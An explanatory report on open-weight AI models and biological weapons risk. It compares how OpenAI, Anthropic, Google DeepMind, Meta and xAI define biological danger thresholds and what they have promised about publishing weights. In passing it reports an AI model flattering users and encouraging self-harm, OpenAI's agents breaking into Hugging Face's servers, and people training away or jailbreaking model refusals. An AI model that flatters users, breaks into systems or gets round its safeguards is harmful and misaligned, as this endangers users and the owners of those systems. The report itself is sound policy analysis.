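# Will AI developers publish the weights of models that could help create novel biological agents? What they have promised, and whether the promises hold

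## Open weights, biological uplift and novel agents

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Companies in the United States, China and France publish such models, and the best trail the leading commercial systems by a few months. A model's skill in biology can help someone develop a vaccine, but some of the same skill could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers cannot take a model back once they have published it, so several have said in advance what they would do if one of their models turned out to be dangerous in this way.

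### Weights, open source and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. They hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, a fairly short program to run them and enough computing power has the whole model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users of Anthropic's Claude, for example, send questions to computers the company controls and get answers back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let customers take home, while others control every dealing customers have with it.

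"Open source" means more than "open weights", though people often use the terms interchangeably. For a model to count as open source, the Open Source Initiative, which sets the standard for open-source software, also requires the developer to release the code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few developers do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the required data information, although a Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of a national model. The distinction matters less for biological risk, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and train it further. But without the data, outsiders can't check what hazardous material a model learned from.

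Some arrangements fall between closed and open weights, such as downloads that require the developer's approval. Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), describes access as a spectrum and puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. Before that point, a developer can still change its filters, watch for misuse, close an account or shut down the whole service.

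### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published a few months later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's downloads at over three million a month. Every existing copy would go on working even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

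People also build new models from the copies. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Many people in many countries may have altered a given copy, which makes it hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

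Developers also can't monitor copies of an open model that people run on their own machines. According to CBS News, when Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open model has no such accounts to ban. It may never learn of the misuse, so it also loses evidence it could have used to improve the next model.

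The French company Mistral reports that its Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three tests. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the company also warns that the protections on its own service do not carry over to copies that customers host themselves. Users can also train away a model's refusals, and RAND, an American research institute, considers this cheap enough to be within reach of many capable actors.

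OpenAI's biology service gives some idea of how much control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. On 30 October 2026 the company launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. It has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but different limits on what it will answer and who may use it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. OpenAI can restrict the looser version to approved organisations because it holds the weights. If it published them, anyone who downloaded them could choose their own limit on what the model answers.

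Closed models are not safe, either. Users sometimes persuade them to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, and Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, assumes that people will find ways around any single safeguard. But the developer of a closed model can respond when this happens.

### Who publishes weights, and why

At the end of 2026, many developers publish model weights. Two American releases came within a day of each other in October: Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, and Beam, with 501 billion, from the start-up Reflection AI (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, its first large open-weight release, and compared it with open models from Nvidia (Nemotron 3 Ultra), Thinking Machines (Inkling 2 Small), Mistral and others (Amazon, 2026). OpenAI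 publishes its gpt-oss models, and Google its Gemma family. The Chinese publishers include Moonshot AI with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai with GLM-5.3, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi. In early December, Moonshot's model had the highest score of any open model on the general index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Anthropic publishes no weights for its Claude models.

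These companies have commercial reasons for publishing weights, but others benefit too. Organisations can keep private data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work and often pay less. Some uses would hardly exist without open weights. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Researchers outside the large companies can study the internals of a capable model, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Open models can also help with defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed ones had misclassified its work as an attack. More than 70 companies signed a letter that month asking policymakers not to prohibit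 open weights.

### What biological uplift means

Biological uplift is the added ability a person gains from a model, over other available means, to make or use a harmful biological agent. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. It may give none to a professional virologist and a great deal to a beginner who would not have known which book to open. Uplift therefore depends on who is asking and what else they have, as well as on the model. Zhang proposes that before testing a model, developers specify the user's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money and time.

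Two cases dominate the discussion. In one, a model helps a novice make a known agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin that already exists or has already been described. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning about this case, that models might help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats. In the other, a model helps an expert make a novel agent, meaning one with properties that no known pathogen or toxin has. A familiar pathogen with one property never before seen in it would also count.

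Helping to create a novel agent is harder for a model than helping with a known one. The knowledge needed for a known agent already exists somewhere, and the model has to find it, explain it and correct the learner's mistakes. For a novel agent, the model would have to contribute something that a trained specialist with access to the literature and colleagues could not readily have worked out. Biology is also hard to predict, so a design that looks sound on a screen may do nothing in a living organism, and only experiments can show whether it works.

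The same difficulty affects testing. Examiners can check a model's answers about known agents against established facts, but nobody can responsibly make a proposed new pathogen to find out whether the model was right. Evidence about novel agents will therefore probably remain indirect.

A model may become useful to experts before it is useful to novices, because experts need less guidance. A model too unreliable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work might still save a specialist a good deal of time, because the specialist would notice its errors. There are far more novices than experts, which is one reason to worry about models that could help novices. Models that could help experts create novel agents are a concern because existing vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests were all made for known agents and may not work against a new one.

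### From information to an attack

RAND's Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. Even with excellent advice, an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

Laboratory skill is a large part of the difficulty of making a biological agent, and much of that skill is never written down. People learn it by working beside someone who already has it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines how problems of expertise and organisation held back past weapons programmes, including some with plenty of money. Whether a model can replace an experienced colleague is one of the main points in dispute. OpenAI now tests its models on this kind of unwritten know-how and on troubleshooting.

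Nobody can test the whole pathway from first question to attack, so researchers measure parts of it. Guerra describes the results as snapshots. A model might also help an attacker in ways that no knowledge test would detect, for example by encouraging someone who would otherwise have given up.

Because the pathway is long, a society can obstruct it at several points. Guerra's team at RAND recommends four kinds of obstacle: limits on access to dangerous information, controls on materials such as made-to-order DNA, early detection of misuse, and a fast response that identifies the attacker. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would directly weaken the limits on information. It would also weaken detection, because no one sees what people ask a private copy. Controls on materials would remain in place. Guerra also thinks that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves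 slow a sophisticated state weapons programme. If that is right, a release matters most for individuals and small groups who have only some of what they need.

### Three questions in one

The question "Will AI developers publish the weights of a model like this?" can mean at least three things, and people often answer one with evidence about another.

*Will a developer knowingly publish such a model?* Published promises are evidence of its intentions. *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Reflection treats open release as its default, though its safety framework (its published policy on dangerous capabilities) allows it to withhold a model whose severe risks no one could reverse after release. But a developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that even after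 extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. An open developer in that position would be unable to show that its model was safe, but a promise that takes effect only on proof of danger would still leave it free to publish.

A developer could keep every promise it has made and still unknowingly publish a model that could help create novel biological agents. Avoiding this depends much more on the quality of its tests than on its good faith. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons, in testimony that Zhang cites, that today's tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". The problem is harder for developers that publish weights, because other people may add abilities by training the model further,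 or find better ways of using it a year later. The developer has to judge before release what anyone could do with the model after such changes and discoveries.

*Will any developer anywhere publish one?* This is probably the question that matters most to the public, because a single release is enough to put them at risk. Suppose twelve developers could each build such a model, and each had a 95% chance of withholding the weights. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all twelve withheld them would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. These numbers are invented, and real developers' decisions are not independent because they watch and copy one another. Still, promises that look reliable individually can together give poor protection, and a developer that has promised nothing adds to the risk.

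The time available may also be short. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 64 days earlier, by Raschka's count. For Amazon's Ergo the gap was 175 days. If biological abilities followed the same pattern, some open developer could match a closed model's new ability two to six months after it appeared. They may not, because Raschka's index measures general ability and closed developers may have reached the same scores privately well before release.

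## How safety frameworks define biological danger

A developer's promise to withhold dangerous models covers only the models it considers dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework that sets a threshold for biological danger, but the thresholds differ. Nearly all of these developers would count a model as dangerous if it could teach novices to make known biological agents. They differ much more over models that help experts make novel ones.

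### If-then commitments

Safety frameworks grew out of a conditional promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay it until certain protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, called such promises if-then commitments. They appeal to people who disagree about whether dangerous models are coming but can still agree on what to do if one arrives. Sceptics give up little by signing, since they expect the condition never to be met. The weakness of these commitments is that someone has to define the dangerous ability precisely enough to recognise it, and the developer usually both writes the definition and decides whether a model meets it.

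Anthropic wrote the first safety framework in September 2023. It modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind became the third large developer with a framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a framework and to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Several signatories publish weights, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

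The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. One company could therefore publish a model that another would withhold, and both would still be keeping their commitments.

### Known agents and novices

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Because this baseline is fixed, a model that meets the definition is High even if other companies have already released equally helpful models.

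Anthropic has a similar threshold, which its system cards call CB-1. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model meets the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's definition of High requires only help with creating the threat, so a model that could help a novice produce a finished agent but not use it would meet OpenAI's definition and might not meet Anthropic's.

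Neither company puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that High could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices (one in ten thousand) or one that enables all of them. Both readings fit the wording, and a developer under pressure to release has a reason to prefer the one under which fewer models count as High. But nobody can reliably estimate such a percentage, so even if the definition included a precise figure, developers might still have to guess whether a model meets it.

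### Novel agents and experts

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's benchmark is a new agent comparable to those in the American health authorities' most dangerous class. A model also reaches Critical, whatever its user's skill, if people could connect it to laboratory equipment and it could then produce a regulated or novel agent without human intervention.

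A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and the support of people who recently earned doctorates at leading universities. Without AI, or with only the best models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it lets the team do without that specialist at every stage from designing the agent to deploying it, and if the weapon could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

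Anthropic has worded this threshold in three ways within fourteen months. The version it added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially improve the abilities of moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The next version, in place until May 2026, concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The present version concerns substituting for a specialist. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it made the latest revision "to better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas records that Anthropic considers it a clarification and not a change of substance.

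The new wording looks like more than a clarification, because it raises the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. A model that saved an expert-backed team six months of work would plausibly have crossed the threshold as it stood in April 2026, because it helped the team. The same model would now fall below the threshold if the team still needed its specialist. Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, since almost any capable model gives experts some help, and a threshold that every model crosses is useless.

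### Expected harm, outcomes and refusals

Google DeepMind makes no distinction between known and novel agents. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version of 17 April, a model reaches the critical capability level if it gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". A reference scenario is an imagined attack that Google's analysts use for the estimate. Expected harm is the probability of each attack multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over the scenarios:

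expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

where p is the probability of an attack and h its damage. The model's contribution is the amount by which this total rises, compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose a model raised the yearly probability of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. It would add 200 expected deaths a year. A model that raised the probability of an attack with ten thousand deaths from 1% to 3% would also add 200. The numbers are invented, but they show why Google has no need of a separate line for novel agents. A novel agent counts for more only if it would do more damage or make an attack more likely.

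In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called the estimates of harm that go into the formula "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It based them on case studies, surveys of experts and its own judgement. The April 2026 version of its framework also added a lower threshold, called a tracked capability level, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

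Meta took catastrophic outcomes as its starting point. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 listed three for chemistry and biology:

- the spread of known weapons with a medium impact to people of low or moderate skill;
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to the same people;
- the development of biological weapons with novel capabilities by highly skilled people.

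Meta then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that led to one of these outcomes, a test that accounts for what people could do without the model.

A framework can define danger by a model's capabilities or by the outcomes of releasing it, and the choice affects how a developer can justify publishing the model. A company can at least try to measure capabilities itself. Outcomes also depend on how many people want to cause harm, how well DNA suppliers check their customers, and how quickly hospitals would notice an outbreak. A developer that defines danger by outcomes can reasonably cite these conditions to conclude that a capable model is safe to publish. But published weights remain in circulation for years, and the conditions may become less favourable during that time.

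xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, used a different measure again. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 allowed it to deploy a model that answered fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions. That is a measure of the model's refusals, not of its knowledge. For a closed model it is at least relevant, because users only ever meet the model with its safeguards switched on. It reveals almost nothing about the danger of published weights, since people can train the refusals away. SpaceXAI now refers to a document with a new name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, so the rule may have changed.

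| Developer | Threshold | Whose ability the model raises | Known or novel agent | Capability or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Novices with a basic technical background | Known | Capability |
| OpenAI | Critical | Experts; or nobody, if the model works without people | Novel; also regulated agents if the model works without people | Capability |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known | Capability |
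| Anthropic | CB-2 | Well-resourced teams that lack a world-leading specialist | Novel | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked capability level | Actors with low to medium resources | Either | Capability, defined by risk of significant harm |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Actors with low to medium resources | Either | Capability, defined by expected severe harm |
| Meta (2025) | First and second outcomes | People of low or moderate skill | Known or equivalent | Outcome |
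| Meta (2025) | Third outcome | Highly skilled people | Novel | Outcome |
| xAI (2025) | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Not specified | Not specified | Neither: a rate of refusal |

### One model under five definitions

Imagine a model that gives an experienced virologist substantial help with novel agents but barely improves a novice's chances of making a known one.

Under OpenAI's framework, this model would not reach the High level, which concerns novices. Critical requires that the model "enable" the virologist to develop the agent, so it would reach that level if the virologist could develop the agent only with the model's help. If the model only sped up work the virologist could already do, it would reach neither level, and OpenAI has no other biological level for models that make experts more productive.

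The model would not reach Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for the same reason that it did not reach OpenAI's High threshold. CB-2 is harder to judge, because by "expert" OpenAI means the person using the model, while Anthropic means the person the model replaces. If the virologist in the example is one of the few hundred world-leading specialists, a model that helps her replaces nobody, so it stays below CB-2 however much time it saves her. It would cross CB-2 if it let a team of less distinguished scientists do what only she could do before.

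Google's definition depends more on the virologist's budget than on her training. A skilled scientist who works alone with little money is a low-resourced actor, so a model's help for her could count toward the critical level. Whether it does would depend on Google's reference scenarios. The model would add almost nothing to the expected harm if those scenarios feature only amateurs. If they include experts acting alone, even a small rise in the probability of a successful attack could matter, because an attack with a novel agent might do enormous damage.

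Under Meta's 2025 framework, the model would clearly fall within the third outcome, but Meta would still have to decide whether the model uniquely enabled an attack. Under xAI's 2025 rule, the model would pass if it refused more than 95% of the restricted questions, however much it could help the virologist once someone removed the refusals.

The example is a little artificial, because a general model able to help create novel agents would probably also contain a great deal of knowledge about existing ones, and might cross the threshold for helping novices too. Specialised models that design proteins or genetic sequences are closer to the example, since experts can use them but novices would hardly know where to begin. A developer that tested such a model only for help to novices could fail to find any danger.

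### "Cannot rule out"

A developer can have good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, good evidence that it has not, or too little evidence to decide. In the third case, developers usually say they "cannot rule out" that it has. This is a weaker claim than "the model is dangerous", though headline writers tend to treat the two as the same.

OpenAI provided an example outside biology in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its Astra model. After three or four weeks of further testing, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. Such doubts may be harder to resolve in biology, because a company can safely let a model attack a copy of a computer system but cannot safely run a comparable trial with a new pathogen.

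Developers therefore sometimes apply the protections for a level as a precaution, without having established that the model reached it. According to gentic.news, Anthropic did this in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. In 2026, OpenAI used similar language in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, which describes the company as "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would develop a biological weapon, and gives the stakes as its reason for acting early.

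SpaceXAI argues that a model which refuses routine biological work makes it harder for doctors and monitoring programmes to detect outbreaks early, and it considers this risk as serious as helping someone with bad intentions. The argument has some force for a closed model, because a danger threshold set too low would lead the model to refuse thousands of legitimate scientists. It is weaker as an argument for publishing weights, because scientists can still use the model through a service if the developer withholds them. The developer can also publish the weights a few months later if withholding them turns out to be a mistake, but it cannot undo their publication.

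Much therefore depends on what a company does by default when it doesn't know whether a model has crossed the line. gentic.news argues that developers are biased toward the verdict "not crossed" because measurement is difficult, and it recommends intermediate warning levels that would trigger caution on weaker evidence. The bias should be strongest for novel agents, where proof would require experiments that nobody will run. A company that waits for such proof could wait through several generations of models. Google's alert thresholds, set slightly below the critical level, are close to the recommended warning levels. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment, so Google DeepMind examines the risk more closely and prepares a response. It can also raise the alert threshold if it concludes that the critical level is still distant.

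### How the companies classify their current models

Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5 in June, in a system card that also covers Claude Fable 5. That card said Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 from helping expert-backed teams to substituting for a specialist. The verdict would have been considerably harder to defend under the older definition. Anthropic nonetheless introduced protective measures in response to both kinds of risk, as gentic.news notes, so the verdict made less difference to users of the closed model than it might seem. A company that withheld weights only when a model crossed a threshold would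 have no such middle course.

OpenAI's most recent biological classification is a rating of High, one level below Critical, for GPT-Rosalind-6, the restricted biology model it launched on 30 October. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* gave the model's predecessor the same rating. Figures reported by Infobae illustrate how a company applies its definition to a model. OpenAI treats a score of 80% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk as a sign of High capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% when OpenAI took its most frequent answer from 32 attempts at each question. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, because safety training might make the model withhold what it knows, and the score rose to 85.0%. With that adjustment, the model exceeded the High thresholds in three of four evaluations.

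GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on the same test before any adjustment. Since the two models share their weights, the fifteen-point gap comes only from their different limits on what they will answer. Anyone deciding whether to publish the weights would need the higher score, or an even higher one, because GPT-Rosalind-6 also refuses some questions. A developer that reported only the raw score of its more cautious version would understate what the model can do. Counting every refusal as correct probably overstates it, since the model would surely get some of those questions wrong, but overstating the risk is safer than understating it.

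In these latest classifications, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic places a model above its threshold for novel agents. OpenAI's only Critical rating, for Astra and the biology model that shares its weights, concerns cybersecurity. The companies made these judgments themselves, and the judgments cover only the models they tested, using the methods of the time. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that its tests measure particular abilities and do not fully assess a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

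OpenAI's definitions may also change soon. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Cybersecurity concerns prompted the rewrite, after one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Astra approached the Critical level. The new version could leave the biological levels unchanged, and OpenAI was still using High and Critical for biology at the end of October.

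## What developers of closed models have promised about their weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their strongest models private. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised safeguards for models that cross their biological thresholds, and most of those safeguards would stop working if the company published the weights. But neither company's framework contains a plain promise not to publish them.

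### Three kinds of statement

An explicit promise would be something like "we will not publish the weights of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon". It states what the company won't do and which models the promise covers, so outsiders could easily tell whether the company had broken it.

An implied promise is about something other than publishing weights, but the company would struggle to keep it after publishing them. A promise to monitor users is stronger in this respect than a promise to protect weights from theft. A company cannot monitor people who run private copies of its model, so publishing would break the first promise. Giving the weights away would make theft unnecessary, so the company could keep the second promise until the day it decided to publish.

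A company that describes its present practice has not promised to continue it, and even a long-standing practice can change quickly. OpenAI published no weights for a large language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025.

### Anthropic's duty to guard its weights

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers protecting model weights from theft and tampering but does not mention publishing them.

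The commitment closest to a promise concerns models at CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training to make known agents. Anthropic commits to keeping the protections it already uses for such models, and adds that "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". These protections include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), limits on who may use a model without them, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls. The classifiers run on Anthropic's computers, so anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without them. Publishing a CB-1 model's weights would therefore break this commitment, which makes the commitment a fairly strong implied promise not to publish them.

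In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its theft protections so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working for a foreign state. It explained that the biological danger came from "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) was more likely to cause than theft. Publishing the weights would give large numbers of users that access, so a company that still held this view would find it hard to justify publishing a model that posed this danger.

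In the policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of models at CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights". This would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic does not commit itself to that level, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. For CB-2, it plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" those for CB-1 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on early detection.

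Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. A version from May 2025 allowed it to deploy, or even store, a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version and dropped its pledge to pause development. It now publishes regular Risk Reports that describe its protections, and promises either to keep to what they describe or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Readers would learn if Anthropic had weakened a protection, but possibly not until the next report, three to six months later, which would be too late if it had published a model's weights.

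The board can also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect but does not have to give earlier notice. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for protecting its weights. Several people would have to approve access, employees would receive only temporary permission, and decoy files would help detect intruders. Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding". They suggest that it regards the weights as among its most valuable property, which gives it a commercial reason to keep them private whatever its safety policy requires.

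### Amodei's position on open weights

In a post on 27 July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by US companies, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that a ban would do little about biological attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

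He did say that open weights may be riskier than closed models, because developers have so little control over them after release. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", wherever their developers are based. He wanted the tests to cover biological, cyber and alignment risks, and left open whether the results would show open models to be more dangerous. He welcomed industry proposals under which less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, could be exempt. He wrote that testing would have to include China to be effective, and thought China might cooperate because preventing biological weapons is in its interest too.

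Amodei disagreed with the claims, made in the letter that more than 70 companies had signed in defence of open weights, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and in biology he feared that attackers would have a strong advantage. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, for which he gave the example of the American vaccine programme during COVID-19. His argument applies to capable models in general, but most strongly to open ones, because a developer that discovers the danger a month after publishing the weights cannot cut off access while others develop a defence.

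The post contains no promise about Anthropic's own weights, and Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails a test. A regulator could forbid publication, or it could allow publication and require the developer only to remove the dangerous knowledge first or to disclose the test result.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect itself from cheaper competition. The accusation is reasonable, since Anthropic would probably benefit if testing delayed its open competitors. But it does not refute the argument about biology, and Amodei proposed the same tests for closed models. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI signed the open-weights letter but is said to be lobbying against open weights. If so, signing the letter is poor evidence of what a company will do with its own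 models.

### OpenAI's changing rules

OpenAI came closer to an explicit promise in its first framework, from December 2023. It promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. The rule did not mention weights, but publishing them is plainly a form of release.

In March 2024, while that rule was in force, OpenAI sent a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency then studying open weights. OpenAI saw benefits both in publishing weights and in offering models through a service. It argued that a developer planning to publish weights should test what malicious users could do by altering the model, including by training it further. It did not say that it would withhold weights above a particular level of biological ability.

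In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the "medium" limit with a condition. It may now deploy a model with High capability, the threshold for helping novices make known agents, once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI deals with open weights in three places in this version of the framework:

- It lists "releasing weights" as a change that can require a new safety review, even of a model it has already deployed.
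- It requires testers to adapt their methods to the access people will have, for example by training the model further "if the weights will be released".
- In a table of possible safeguards, it includes the release of weights among the conditions of access that it could vary from one user to another.

OpenAI therefore treats publishing the weights as a decision to assess and does not rule it out. The table also allows for giving them to a trusted laboratory while withholding them from everyone else.

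The condition for High models is still hard to meet. OpenAI groups its safeguards against malicious users under three arguments it could make: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch them before they did serious harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. After publishing the weights, OpenAI could no longer monitor users or choose them, so it would have to rely on the first argument. Training the model to refuse would not be enough, because people can train the refusals away. Of the measures OpenAI lists, removing dangerous knowledge from the model has the best chance of still working after people download it. OpenAI could therefore publish the weights of a High model without breaking its framework only if it could show that the risk was low in copies that other people had altered.

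OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" of Critical models, which include those that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent, until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself sets the standard for adequacy and decides when it has been met. In cybersecurity, it designated Astra as Critical and began releasing it with stronger safeguards two days later. Astra remained a closed model, and safeguards for a Critical biological model might be harder to devise.

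OpenAI's security rules also don't settle whether it will publish weights. In its list of practices for High models, the company writes that "for all models, especially those presenting High capabilities, access must be strictly limited". Taken literally, this would forbid publishing any weights, but OpenAI evidently meant it to stop intruders and careless employees. It published gpt-oss less than four months later, after testing what the models could do once altered. This is a good reason not to treat promises to prevent theft, including Anthropic's, as promises not to publish.

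OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, makes the limit clearer. Its security measures cover "unreleased model weights", so the duty ends when OpenAI decides to publish. The measures include encryption, continuous monitoring and a requirement that several people approve access. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, taking into account how it plans to distribute the model. This implies a promise about open weights, since the remaining risk is higher when nobody can monitor use, but OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable.

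In this document, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI is now rewriting that framework and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), introducing security safeguards earlier in development. In September, it still applied the April 2025 version of the framework to Astra.

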